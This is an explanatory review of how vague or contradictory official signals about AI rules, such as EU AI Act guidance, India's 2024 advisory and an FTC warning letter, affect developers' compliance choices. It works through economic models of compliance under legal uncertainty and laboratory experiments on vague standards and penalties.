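# How Conflicting Official Signals about AI Rules Shape What Developers Do

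## What conflicting official signals are, and how a firm can respond

Conflicting official signals are statements or acts by public authorities that concern the same conduct and that a firm cannot rely on all at once. A statute may forbid something that a minister calls permissible, or one country may require what another prohibits. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often meet such signals because most law written specifically for AI is only a few years old and much of its meaning is unsettled. In response, one developer tests more than the law turns out to require, another keeps its product out of the country, and a third changes nothing.

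### Who speaks for the state, and with what force

Legislatures, ministers, regulators and courts all make official statements about what a developer may do, but these differ in legal force. A statute binds everyone it covers until the legislature amends it or, where judges have the power, a court strikes it down. Legislatures also authorise agencies to write detailed rules, which are also binding. In the United States, an agency must normally publish a draft and take public comments before finalising such a rule.

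Guidance has less force. *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (Congressional Research Service, 2021), a briefing for the US Congress, divides it into interpretive rules, in which an agency explains how it reads the law, and policy statements, in which an agency announces how it plans to use its discretion, for instance which breaches it will pursue first. Lawyers widely agree that policy statements are not legally binding, but they agree less about interpretive rules.

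In practice, firms may feel pressure to follow guidance whatever its formal status. Courts also consider a document's effect, not only its label. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. agreed to review an Environmental Protection Agency document on air-pollution monitoring, despite its standard disclaimer that it was not binding, because it obliged state authorities to change the permits that companies needed. The same court declined to review the agency's guidance on mining permits, which state authorities were free to ignore. A court may refuse to consider a policy statement until the agency applies it to somebody, so a firm often has to act before any judge decides whether the agency has the law right.

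European law has a similar gap between binding text and official reading. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, is directly binding and regulates, among other things, general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines under which a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide the Commission's own enforcement. A developer just under the threshold can therefore expect the Commission not to treat its model as general-purpose,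 but has no guarantee that a court would agree.

A minister's remark carries even less legal weight. SCC Online's *Ministers and the freedom to make 'hurtful' statements* recounts a January 2023 case in which four of five Indian Supreme Court judges held that courts cannot attribute a minister's statement to the government, even when it concerns affairs of state. Justice Nagarathna dissented, and would have attributed a disparaging statement to the government if it also embodied the government's views. The case arose from a politician's comment on a rape, so it bears on business regulation only by analogy. A minister's post on social media does not bind a court, but it may be quite good evidence of what the ministry intends to enforce, and firms read it that way.

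### Four kinds of conflict

A single text can give conflicting signals when a rule is vague enough to support incompatible readings. The AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and govern their data, but leaves the detail to later instruments. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, describe three layers: the Act's general duties, the regulatory texts that spell them out, and the software requirements and tests that engineers derive from those texts. The middle layer includes both binding texts, such as the Commission's implementing acts, and non-binding ones, such as technical standards. The Commission had yet to adopt the standards when they wrote, so developers largely had to translate the general duties into requirements and tests themselves. TechNews' *歐美 AI 監管死線逼近* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, likewise portrays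 AI companies as quasi-interpreters of the law, who turn abstract requirements into concrete rules for a chatbot. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that legislators cannot remove the uncertainty in advance, and that within limits it usefully gives firms, regulators and standards bodies room to work out what the words should mean.

Officials in the same government can also contradict each other. In March 2024, India's technology ministry told platforms to seek permission before releasing untested AI models. A minister then posted on X that startups were exempt. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the discrepancy at the time.

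A rule can be clear at any given time and still keep changing. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law, moved some of the AI Act's dates before they arrived. A firm that prepares early for one version of a rule risks paying for work that the next version makes unnecessary.

Finally, two governments may make demands that a firm cannot easily meet together. Reuters' *FTC Chair warns tech firms not to weaken data privacy* (2025) reported that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to Apple, Alphabet and other technology companies in August 2025. In the letter he argued that a company which weakened encryption, or censored Americans, to satisfy British or EU law could breach the American ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The letter is a warning and creates no new rule. Much of it concerns companies that apply a foreign requirement to users everywhere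 because one worldwide policy is simpler to run. A company could often obey both governments by keeping separate versions for separate countries, though this would cost more. That is harder if a government wants it to weaken an encryption system that all its users share.

### Doubt about the rule and doubt about enforcement

*Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a Brookings Institution commentary by Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), defines regulatory uncertainty to include both unclear rules and unpredictable application and enforcement. This definition combines rule ambiguity and enforcement ambiguity, which can have opposite effects. Rule ambiguity is doubt about what the law requires, while enforcement ambiguity is doubt about whether anyone will pursue a breach, even where the requirement is clear.

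Larkfield, an invented company, makes software that ranks job applicants. The law requires it to test the software for bias. Light testing costs €1 million, thorough testing costs €3 million, and the fine for testing too little is €10 million. If the law clearly accepts light testing, Larkfield does only that.

Now suppose the law requires only "adequate" testing. Larkfield's lawyers see a 40% chance that a court would require thorough testing, and the regulator pursues every breach. Light testing has an expected cost of €5 million (€1 million for the tests plus 40% of the €10 million fine). Thorough testing costs €3 million with no risk of a fine, so Larkfield chooses it. There is a 60% chance that the extra €2 million was unnecessary. Economists and lawyers use the term overcompliance for taking more care, to be safe, than the law turns out to require.

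In another version of the example, the law plainly demands thorough testing, but the regulator has few staff, and Larkfield puts the chance of the regulator bringing a case at 10%. Light testing now has an expected cost of €2 million, and Larkfield chooses it, breaking the law.

The same calculation applies to both decisions. Light testing saves €2 million but risks a €10 million fine, so it makes financial sense when the chance of a fine is below 20%. Rule ambiguity raised that chance from zero to 40%, while enforcement ambiguity cut it from 100% to 10%. With both kinds of ambiguity, the chance is 40% of 10%, or 4%, and Larkfield tests lightly. A vague rule doesn't always make a firm more cautious. If the lawyers had put the odds of a strict reading at 15%, Larkfield would have chosen light testing even if the regulator caught every breach. The calculation leaves out lawsuits from rejected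 applicants and damage to the company's reputation, both of which would push Larkfield towards more care.

Governments sometimes create enforcement ambiguity on purpose. A non-enforcement assurance is an official promise not to penalise conduct that a statute still forbids. Companies that serve TikTok received such assurances in the United States in 2025. An assurance makes a penalty less likely while it holds but does not change the law. Legislators can also bring a duty into force before the power to punish breaches of it. Providers of new general-purpose models had to comply with the AI Act from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later.

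### What a firm can do

The table lists six responses, with the trace that an outsider could look for.

| Response | What the firm does | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious compliance | Follows a strict reading of the rule, sometimes to the point of overcompliance | Bigger compliance teams and budgets; extra testing; features that the firm removes without an order |
| Withholding | Does not offer a product, or delays it, where the rules are doubtful | Launch dates and feature lists that differ by country |
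| Relocation | Moves training, staff or legal establishment to another jurisdiction | Company registrations, job advertisements, data-centre sites |
| Treating the rule as unenforced | Carries on as before because a penalty seems unlikely | No change in conduct; breaches that outside audits turn up |
| Symbolic compliance | Produces the documents or notices a rule suggests without changing the conduct it aims at | New policies and notices alongside unchanged conduct |
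| Lobbying or suing | Tries to change the rule, or to get a court's ruling on it | Lobbying registers, consultation responses, court filings |

Firms can combine several responses to unclear rules. *Strategizing in an Unpredictable Climate* (2011), a worldwide survey of companies facing undecided climate rules after the Kyoto Protocol, sorts their strategies into offensive, defensive and passive ones. "Daredevils" used only offensive strategies, "coordinators" added defensive ones, "hedgers" used all three types, and "gamblers" made no specific effort to cope. Firms that perceived more uncertainty used a wider range of strategies. If AI developers behave similarly, a company may well lobby against a rule, prepare to comply with it and hold back a product in the same month, and none of those actions alone would reveal its view of the law.

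Companies can become cautious before a rule exists. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, reports that staff working on the ethics and safety of AI products cite expected laws as well as current ones to get funding for their work. This works best in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments. A growing compliance budget is therefore weak evidence about any particular rule.

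Withholding is very hard to detect when a firm drops an idea before announcing it, unlike when a product goes on sale in one country but not in its neighbour. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) covers AI systems that were abandoned or never started. The legal reasons it lists include "regulatory flight", in which organisations choose not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules. It also lists missing guidance and uncertainty about how to interpret new rules as reasons for slow or hampered development.

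Detecting symbolic compliance requires measuring both a firm's paperwork and its conduct. Research on climate policy hints at when to expect it. *U.S. corporations’ climate change strategies in response to foreign and domestic regulation* found that companies with experience of both domestic and foreign regulation were less likely to draw up emission reduction plans than those with experience of only one. The proposed explanation is that attention and uncertainty together lead companies to favour low-effort signals of involvement over commitments that outsiders can check. For AI, *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) similarly argues that firms facing heavier duties have an incentive to reduce their formal exposure rather than their real impact, or to shift functions across borders. This argument is theoretical, and the paper does not count how many firms did so.

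Of the possible responses, treating a rule as unenforced leaves the least evidence, because the firm keeps doing what it did before. A firm that has never heard of the rule, or sincerely believes the rule does not cover it, behaves the same way.

### Telling uncertainty apart from cost

Most claims about the effects of conflicting signals are hard to prove because an expensive rule and an unclear one can produce identical behaviour. Suppose Larkfield could earn €2.5 million, before testing costs, in a small country. If the law there clearly accepts light testing, Larkfield enters the market. If the law clearly demands thorough testing, which costs €3 million, it stays out. If the law is vague in the way described earlier and the regulator is vigilant, thorough testing is again the cheapest safe course, so Larkfield again stays out. An observer sees the same missing product under the strict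 law and the vague one. Larkfield could truthfully blame uncertainty under the vague law, but clarifying that law would bring the product to market only if the clarified version accepted light testing.

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen maintain that uncertainty disrupts innovation far more than regulation itself does, but their own account of the evidence shows how hard this is to establish. They note that some firms moved from radical to incremental innovation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and suggest that doubt about how to comply may explain part of the shift. The cost of complying could also explain it. They add that regulations rarely change in isolation, that firms misreport their activities in surveys, and that studies of start-ups mostly observe the ones that survived.

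Firms also have reasons to blame uncertainty. A company that complains of unclear rules appears to want help obeying them, which makes a better public case than asking for weaker rules. When Meta declined in July 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way to show compliance, it cited both legal uncertainties and measures that went beyond the AI Act, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The statement doesn't show whether the uncertainty or the added burden decided the matter.

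Economists have separated the effect of expected enforcement from that of costs in at least one industry. *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2024) examines American coal plants that faced a federal limit on mercury and other toxic emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency issued the rule in 2012, opponents challenged it up to the Supreme Court, and plants had to comply by 2016. Closures alone could not show whether owners expected enforcement, since a plant might also close because closing was cheap. But several states had their own mercury rules, which owners had seldom contested and had little reason to doubt. The economists estimated what owners believed by comparing plants under those state rules with plants under the federal one. The perceived probability of federal enforcement fell from 100% in 2012 to about 43% in 2014, then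 returned to nearly 100% in 2015. The comparison is imperfect because some state rules were weaker, and the economists had to let compliance costs differ between the two groups.

They also use simple arithmetic to show why resolving uncertainty can make a plant either more or less likely to close. In one case, a plant expects $150 million in future profit, and a contested rule with even odds of surviving in court would cost it $200 million. If the plant must decide before the court rules, it expects to come out $50 million ahead and stays open. If the court rules first, the plant closes half the time. In a second case, the expected profit is only $50 million, so the plant closes for certain if it must decide before the ruling, but only half the time if it can decide afterward. Many real coal plants were close to the second case. In the economists' simulation, resolving in 2012 whether the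 rule would survive would have raised the industry's expected profits by $1.39 billion, and also its pollution, partly because fewer plants would have closed.

Researchers can seldom make such a convenient comparison among AI developers. A large developer usually sells the same model in many places, and a law tends to reach all of its competitors on the same day. Researchers need a natural experiment, a real event that changes conditions for some firms and not others. Ideally, an official would create or remove doubt about a rule while the cost of obeying it stayed the same.

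## Models of how firms act when the law is uncertain

A real firm usually decides how many tests to run, how much to document and how many features to leave out, whereas Larkfield, the invented hiring-software company, could only choose between light and thorough testing. Since the 1980s, economists have modelled how a firm makes such decisions before it knows what standard a court will apply. The best-known result is that moderate uncertainty makes the firm more careful than a clear rule would, while great uncertainty can make it less careful.

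### Why doubt pushes both ways

In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985), two economists at the FTC, describe a firm's conduct by a single number, x, the level of some harmful activity. One of their examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. Accepting a higher risk of fire lets the railway run more trains or spend less on spark arresters, but it harms the neighbours. The best level for society, x*, is the point where a little more risk would benefit the railway as much as it would harm the neighbours.

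A court sets a legal limit, x*. A railway that exceeds the limit pays for all the harm it causes, and one that stays within it pays nothing. A railway that knows the limit will operate exactly at it.

Now suppose the railway has to choose before it knows the limit. Let B(x) be its benefit, L(x) the harm, and q(x) the chance that the limit turns out to be below x, so that the railway has to pay. It expects to gain B(x) − q(x)L(x). Starting from x*, the gain from taking slightly more risk is

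[1 − q(x*)] · L′(x*) − q′(x*) · L(x*)

where the dashes mark rates of change. The first part is positive. The railway may escape liability altogether, in which case it never pays for the extra harm, just as a thief who may not be caught is less afraid of the sentence. The second part counts against extra risk, because more risk raises the chance of paying for the whole harm, including the harm that a law-abiding railway would have caused free of charge. If the second part is larger, the railway holds back more than is best for society. If the first is larger, it holds back too little.

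The push towards caution therefore comes from the sudden jump in what the firm owes once it exceeds the legal limit. If courts charged only for the harm above the limit, that push would disappear and doubt could only make firms less careful. Even when a court is as likely to be too strict as too lenient, the two kinds of error don't cancel out, and the firm generally complies too much or too little. Calfee and Craswell also show that raising fines in proportion to the chance of escaping them, a traditional remedy for weak enforcement, can be wrong for vague laws. Where firms already overcomply, the right correction is a smaller penalty.

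This analysis assumes a risk-neutral firm, one that cares only about average outcomes. A firm that dislikes risk will be more cautious. Calfee and Craswell measure overcompliance against what is best for society, while a company's lawyers would measure it against what the court eventually requires. These benchmarks match only if the legal standard is set at the social optimum.

### A worked illustration

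Many regulators impose a fine that does not depend on the exact harm. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, restate the model for that case, with x now standing for the firm's caution instead of its harmful activity. With a chance of enforcement added, the firm picks x to minimise

cx + pF · P(S > x)

Here c is the cost of each unit of caution, S the unknown standard, F the fine, p the chance that the regulator acts on a breach, and P(S > x) the chance that the standard is higher than the firm's caution, x.

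These numbers are illustrative and describe no real firm or law. Caution costs 1 per unit and the fine is 100, which matches Larkfield's €10 million fine if a unit of money is €100,000. The firm's lawyers think the standard is most likely 50, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) around that figure. The standard deviation measures the width of the curve.

| Standard deviation | Chance of enforcement | Cheapest level of caution | Total expected cost | Chance that this satisfies the law | Choice if the market is worth 70 |
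|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear rule) | 100% | 50 | 50 | 100% | Complies |
| 5 | 100% | 60.2 | 62.3 | 98% | Complies, with a margin |
| 20 | 100% | 73.5 | 85.5 | 88% | Leaves |
| 35 | 100% | 0 | 92.3 | 8% | Leaves |
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 50 | Almost nil | Stays and ignores the rule |

With a standard deviation of 5, a firm at 50 has an even chance of falling short. One more unit of caution cuts that chance by about 8 percentage points, which saves 8 in expected fines and costs only 1. The firm keeps adding caution until another unit would cut the chance by only one percentage point, at about 60. With a standard deviation of 20, each unit cuts the chance by less at first, but adding caution remains worth the cost up to about 74.

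When uncertainty is at 35, an extra unit of care never lowers the chance of liability by much more than one percentage point. The best careful choice, about 68 units, has a total expected cost of 98. Taking no care has an expected cost of 92, because there is an 8% chance that the law turns out to require nothing. The firm therefore takes no care, so its behaviour jumps from very careful to careless as uncertainty grows.

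Halving the chance of enforcement has the same effect at a much lower level of doubt. Ignoring the rule then costs 50, while the best careful choice costs about 61. If the rule were clear, complying would also cost 50, and the firm would be indifferent between the two. A firm can ignore a vague, weakly enforced rule when it might have followed a clear rule with the same enforcement, because vagueness raises the cost of being careful but not the cost of a breach.

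The last column adds the option of withholding. A firm that can earn 70 in the market, before these costs, stays as long as its best option costs less than 70. It complies under modest doubt and leaves when the standard deviation is 20 or 35. At 35, it would have ignored the rule if it could not withhold. Large doubt therefore leads firms to ignore the rule only in markets that are worth enough to them. In the halved case, the firm stays, ignores the rule and expects to earn 20 after costs.

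### Clearer rules and more lawful conduct

For many laws, nobody can say what the socially best conduct would be. *Probabilistic Compliance* (Raskolnikov 2017) therefore drops that benchmark and measures compliance by the chance that the authorities would uphold what the firm did. The model closely resembles Calfee and Craswell's. A firm wants some benefit, such as a tax exemption for a merger, and keeps it only if the authority finds that the firm met a vague test. More effort raises the chance of success but costs more. The authority examines every case, and a firm that fails loses only the benefit.

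Much of the ambiguity disappears when the measure is the chance that the firm's conduct is lawful. Raskolnikov re-ran a simulation from Craswell and Calfee's later journal article, in which the socially best level of a harmful activity is 500. The firm chooses 497 when it has almost no doubt about the law and 500 when the standard deviation is 400, so the two cases look almost the same. But the chance that its conduct is lawful is close to 100% in the first case and 50% in the second. At a standard deviation of 100, the firm cuts its activity to 407 and has an 82% chance of complying. Across forty such scenarios with symmetric doubt, less doubt generally brought a higher chance of compliance and usually left the firm better off.

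The worked illustration follows the same pattern. If a regulator's guidance narrows the standard deviation from 20 to 5, the firm reduces its caution from about 74 to about 60, and its chance of complying with the law rises from 88% to 98%. A regulator who watched only the testing budget would conclude that the guidance had made the firm careless. Raskolnikov thinks officials make this mistake when they keep a rule vague to scare firms away from the legal limit. In defining "substantial business activities" for companies that move their legal home abroad, the US Treasury began with a test that included a safe harbour and examples, replaced it with a vaguer one, and ended with a 25% threshold. Raskolnikov regards the vaguer test as a probable error and the threshold as an improvement.

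Nine of the forty scenarios broke the pattern over part of their range, always where legal uncertainty was extreme. Raskolnikov argues that a bell curve represents such wide uncertainty poorly, because it gives even flagrant conduct a fair chance of being lawful. In practice, lawyers usually know that some conduct is certainly lawful and some certainly unlawful.

The objection changes the result of the illustration. If the standard must lie between 0 and 100 and the rest of the wide bell curve is unchanged, doing nothing costs the full 100, while caution of about 77 costs only 94, so the firm is careful again. The finding that great doubt makes firms careless is therefore less robust than the finding that modest doubt makes them cautious. Weak enforcement is a more robust cause of carelessness. In Raskolnikov's simulations, a firm evades the law once the chance of scrutiny falls below roughly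 10%.

Lawyers can also gradually reduce compliance while the law stays the same, and Raskolnikov describes two ways this happens. First, advisers who work on the same vague term tend to converge on one reading, so they become more confident than the law justifies, and their clients leave smaller safety margins. Second, clients press for less demanding readings. For example, one tax rule requires a company to transfer "substantially all" of its assets. Lawyers might first advise that 80% should be enough. If the tax authority does not object, they begin to treat 80% as safe and give their earlier, more hesitant advice about a lower percentage. In one deliberately extreme simulation, this drift cuts a client's true chance of success from 91% to 19%.

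Raskolnikov calls this account somewhat speculative because it rests on personal experience in legal practice and conversations with lawyers. As a remedy, Raskolnikov proposes that regulators either clarify the rule or remind everyone that it is still unclear. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gave such a reminder when it told accountants that a 5% rule of thumb does not settle whether a misstatement is material.

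### Who gains and who loses from doubt

In the basic model with a fixed fine, more legal uncertainty can either help or hurt the firm. Baker and Raskolnikov find that it hurts the firm when the regulator concentrates on the worst breaches. Suppose a firm takes 50 units of caution, and the standard is equally likely to turn out to be 30 or 70. The firm has a 50% chance of falling short by 20. If the possible standards are instead 10 and 90, it has the same chance of falling short, but by 40. Its expected penalty stays the same if the chance of enforcement is fixed, but doubles if that chance rises in proportion to the shortfall. The firm gains nothing from the wider margin when the standard turns out to be lenient. Fines that rise with the seriousness of the breach have the same effect.

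In this model, doubt about inspections or the size of fines changes a firm's conduct only if it changes the penalty the firm expects on average. A firm that expects a 10% chance of inspection behaves exactly like one that thinks the chance is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, because the average is the same. An official can lower the expected penalty by hinting that the regulator will be lenient, but not merely by keeping the inspection plan secret.

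Vagueness can even help a firm that needs advance permission from a cautious regulator, one that approves only requests well within the legal limit. The regulator may read the rule leniently and approve the request, and if it reads the rule very strictly, the firm faces nothing worse than an ordinary refusal.

Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton in which three quarters of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions said they would pay more tax in return for clearer guidance on tax planning. This fits the model, but managers who simply dislike risk would answer the same way, and saying yes to a hypothetical question did not commit the businesses to paying.

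Legal uncertainty may benefit society even where it does not benefit firms. *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen* (Lang, 2016) models a firm that decides whether to do something the law may forbid. For example, EU competition law exempts certain restrictive agreements between companies with market shares below 30%, but a firm cannot be sure how the European Commission will measure its share.

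Suppose the penalty is 100. A firm with a true share of 25% sees a 20% chance that the Commission's estimate will exceed the limit, so it goes ahead only if the agreement is worth more than 20. A firm with a true share of 35% sees an 80% chance of a penalty, so it goes ahead only if the agreement is worth more than 80. With perfect measurement, the first firm would go ahead if the agreement were worth anything at all, and the second only if it were worth more than 100. Uncertainty therefore discourages low-value conduct just inside the limit and allows some high-value conduct just outside it. This gives the regulator, which cannot observe an agreement's value to a firm, a form of sorting that a sharp limit could not provide.

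The benefit holds only while the doubt is not too large. It also depends on the strong assumptions that the regulator sets its threshold at the best level for society and that, among firms with the same market share, those that gain more do not also do more harm. The second assumption looks doubtful for a developer whose profit comes from the harmful feature itself. Lang does not advise legislators to write vague rules on purpose.

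*Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) gives another reason why firms may behave differently under the same vague rule. Firms required to take "reasonable" care guess what is reasonable partly from their own costs. Firms that can take care cheaply assume that the law expects a lot, and firms that find it expensive assume that it expects less. A company with a large testing team might therefore read the same statutory requirement more strictly than a start-up, even if both read it in good faith.

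### Waiting before an irreversible investment

In these compliance models, the firm acts once, under current law. Uncertainty about future law is a different problem because, as Raskolnikov points out, a firm cannot adjust its conduct today to improve its odds under a future rule that nobody knows. But it can wait, and economists have long argued that waiting has a value of its own when a firm cannot recover its investment.

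Suppose a product costs 60 to build and the law will be settled next year. The product will earn 100 if the law is lenient and 40 if it is strict, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Building now gives an expected profit of 10. A firm that waits loses some early sales, so it earns only 90 under the lenient law, for a profit of 30, but it avoids building at all under the strict one. Its expected profit is 15, so it waits, even though building now would be profitable on average.

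The argument holds only if the spending is hard to recover and delay costs little. If the firm could sell its equipment for the full 60 on learning that the law was strict, building now would be worth 20 and it would not wait. If a rival would take the early customers and cut the later revenue to 75, waiting would be worth only 7.5 and the firm would build at once. In a fast-moving market such as AI, the cost of delay could easily outweigh the benefit of waiting.

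Finally, waiting makes sense only if the firm expects an answer. If the question will never be settled, a firm that waits gives up sales and learns nothing. When officials contradict each other, a firm cannot easily judge whether an answer is coming, since a new statement may be final or may itself be reversed. Muchmore (2016) argues that large swings between certainty and uncertainty are likely to be worse than a steady, moderate level of doubt. With steady doubt, a firm at least has no reason to keep postponing its decision until the next announcement.

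### When nobody knows the odds

Every calculation so far assumed the firm knew the probabilities. Economists call this risk, and distinguish it from ambiguity, where the odds are unknown. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix of the two, a preference called ambiguity aversion.

Stevenson (2004), in *Toward a New Theory of Notice and Deterrence*, builds a theory of criminal law on ambiguity aversion. Most people do not know the exact boundaries of offences or the penalties for them, yet punishment still seems to deter. Stevenson argues that this uncertainty makes people keep well clear of both. An ambiguity-averse firm that puts the chance of a fine somewhere between 5% and 15% might act as if it were 15%, whereas the firm in Baker and Raskolnikov's model would use the average.

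Stevenson considers excess caution a small problem in criminal law because society loses little when people avoid conduct that merely resembles a crime. That reasoning does not carry over to AI rules, where conduct near the legal limit includes developing useful products. It is also unsettled whether ambiguity makes people more or less cautious. Chopard and Obidzinski (2021), in *Public law enforcement under ambiguity*, model potential offenders who may be optimistic or pessimistic about their chances of being caught, and an optimist expects a smaller fine than the true odds imply. Barnum and Nagin report that ambiguity can strengthen deterrence in some circumstances and weaken it in others, and researchers have also tested its effect in laboratory experiments.

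### What changes when officials contradict each other

Each of these models relies on something that a contradiction can remove, so they may not cover conflicting signals without changes, even though Lang lists contradictory procedures among the possible sources of legal doubt.

| Model | What it relies on | What a contradiction can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Calfee and Craswell | One unknown limit, and odds that the firm knows | The single limit, if two authorities each apply their own |
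| Raskolnikov | Expert opinion clustered around one most likely reading | The cluster, if opinion splits between two officials |
| Baker and Raskolnikov | A regulator that ranks breaches by how far they fall short | The ranking, if a grave breach for one agency is lawful for another |
| Lang | One authority that sets the threshold at the best level for society | The authority, if nobody controls where the line falls |
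| Delayed investment | A date by which the firm will know more | The date, if officials may reverse themselves again |

Conflicting official readings of a law can make a firm's level of caution change sharply. Suppose a statute seems to demand 80 units of caution, a minister has announced that 20 are enough, and each unit costs 1. A firm that falls short of whichever standard prevails is certain to be fined 100. The firm gains nothing by choosing a level in between, because 50 units cost more than 20 and protect no better. If it gives the minister's reading an even chance of prevailing, it takes 20 units at an expected cost of 70, instead of 80 units at a cost of 80. If it lowers that chance to 30%, the expected cost of taking 20 units rises to 90, so it takes 80 instead. One speech or court ruling that moves the firm's estimate past 40%, where the two choices cost the same, could therefore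 quadruple its caution or cut it by three quarters. Under a single vague rule, the same news might shift its caution only slightly.

In all of these models, more caution makes a penalty less likely. This may not hold when governments contradict each other. If two governments make opposite demands about encryption, a company that complies with one risks a penalty from the other. Unless it can keep separate versions of its product, it has to weigh which government is more likely to act and how much it could lose to each.

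In the formula, a non-enforcement assurance lowers only p. In the illustration, halving p was enough to make a careful firm ignore the rule. But the models treat p as fixed, and an assurance can lapse. If a later official can still punish what the firm did while the assurance was in force, the firm should include that chance in its calculation, though no formula gives its size.

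## Laboratory and survey experiments on vague rules

In experiments, researchers can make a rule vaguer without making it more expensive to obey, a comparison that real laws seldom allow. Most of these experiments use students who play for small sums, so they are better evidence about the logic of the economic models than about companies. However, two experiments on AI rules recruited business managers and trainee developers.

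### Doubt about the standard

Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, tested the central prediction of Calfee and Craswell in a laboratory experiment at Jena. Participants chose a level of activity, and a threshold outside their control represented the legal standard. The experimenters changed how much that threshold could vary.

As variability increased, the level of activity followed a U shape, and caution followed an inverted U. When variability was slight, participants overcomplied, choosing less activity than was best for society. When it was greater, they chose more than was best. Raskolnikov's re-run of the Craswell and Calfee simulation produced the same pattern.

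The experiment therefore supports both halves of the prediction, but some details fit less well. Vagueness made people overcomply only when variability was low, and compliant choices became gradually rarer as variability increased. Even minimal variability made individuals so erratic that the standard no longer coordinated their behaviour. In the model, by contrast, firms with the same costs and beliefs all choose the same level of caution, and a little doubt shifts them all slightly. The average choice in the laboratory may therefore match the theory while describing few of the participants. The spread in choices matters to a regulator if the least careful firms cause most of the harm.

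Hoeppner's *List of Publications & Research Projects* (2021) still listed the study as a working paper five years later, so it deserves less weight than a published result that other laboratories have replicated.

The person in a company who decides how careful to be usually decides for someone else. A lawyer who approves a risky launch may take the blame if it goes wrong, while the company bears the losses from excess caution. Economists have reproduced this situation in experiments where one participant, the agent, acts for another and must meet a vague standard. Agents made worse decisions for the people they represented to raise their own chance of meeting the standard. How far they did so depended heavily on how vague the standard was, but reducing the uncertainty, or the agent's financial liability, did not always stop this behavior.

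### Doubt about the penalty

In Baker and Raskolnikov's model, doubt about inspections or fines matters only if it changes the average penalty a firm expects. A speeding game at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested a similar claim with 125 participants. In each round a participant could obey the limit and earn 60 cents, or speed and earn a dollar minus any fine. One penalty regime carried a one-in-three chance of a 90-cent fine, and the other a two-in-three chance of a 45-cent fine. On average, both cost a speeder 30 cents, so speeding paid 10 cents more than obeying.

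For the first ten rounds, participants knew only that each regime was equally likely to apply. In later rounds, they learned which one was in force before they decided whether to speed. They sped in about 60% of the uncertain rounds and significantly more often once they knew the regime. Uncertainty deterred them even though the expected fine was no higher, whereas someone who cared only about averages would have behaved the same way throughout. Participants also responded strongly when the experimenters raised the expected fine to 50 cents, which meant that speeding lost money on average.

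The uncertain rounds always came first, so practice could explain part of the difference, although the researchers found a trend over time in only one of twelve checks. Participants also knew all the odds, unlike a firm guessing at a regulator's intentions, so the researchers suggest that their result may understate the effect of real uncertainty.

A later experiment at Purdue University shows that hiding how enforcement is divided can also backfire. The 182 students played either officers, who decided how heavily to watch two roads, or drivers, who could speed on one of the roads or not speed at all. The instructions used neutral words and did not mention police. In some rounds drivers saw how heavily officers were watching each road, and in others they saw only the total. Hiding the details made drivers more cautious when total monitoring was light and bolder when it was heavy. Officers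 earned more in some rounds when drivers obeyed, and in others when they caught speeders. Under both pay schemes officers did better by revealing their plans, and when they had the choice they revealed them about 70% of the time.

One explanation is that people avoid uncertainty when they expect to come out ahead and gamble when they expect to lose. Another is that the participants differed in their willingness to take risks. In that case, cautious drivers have already stopped speeding under heavy monitoring, so any change comes from the gamblers, while under light monitoring it comes from the cautious drivers. Either way, the results are compatible with those from Santa Barbara, where speeding was profitable on average and uncertainty discouraged it. By analogy, keeping inspection plans secret would help a thinly staffed regulator more than a well-funded one.

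Doubt also affects the people who impose penalties. In *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014), participants acted as potential thieves and as judges who saw only an unreliable signal of guilt. Judges were less likely to punish a suspect when both the fine and the uncertainty were high, and they worried far more about punishing the innocent than about letting the guilty go. The judges doubted the facts, not the law, but a regulator unsure of its own rule may also hesitate to impose a very large fine. If so, raising the maximum fine for breaking a vague rule could make it less likely that anyone is fined. The thieves also stole much less often than they would have if they had cared only about maximising their earnings, which suggests that a purely financial calculation overstates how readily people break rules.

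### Precise rules and loose standards

Behavioural researchers disagree about whether lawmakers should write precise rules. A precise rule focuses people's attention and gives them a goal, while a vague one lets otherwise honest people interpret it creatively and barely notice that they are doing wrong. But detailed instructions can signal distrust, and people who resent them may do only the minimum or less.

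*Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms* supports precise rules, at least where compliance is voluntary. Participants faced rules that cost them money to follow, and the experimenters made the rules ambiguous for some of them. Some participants also saw a peer follow, bend or break the rules. According to the title, ambiguity led people to break the rules when that suited them.

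This seems to contradict the Jena result, in which slight vagueness made people more careful. The penalty probably explains the difference. If nobody enforces a rule, people have no sudden jump in liability to avoid, and vagueness mainly gives them excuses. For AI developers, a vague statutory duty with heavy fines and a vague voluntary commitment may therefore have opposite effects, even if their wording is identical.

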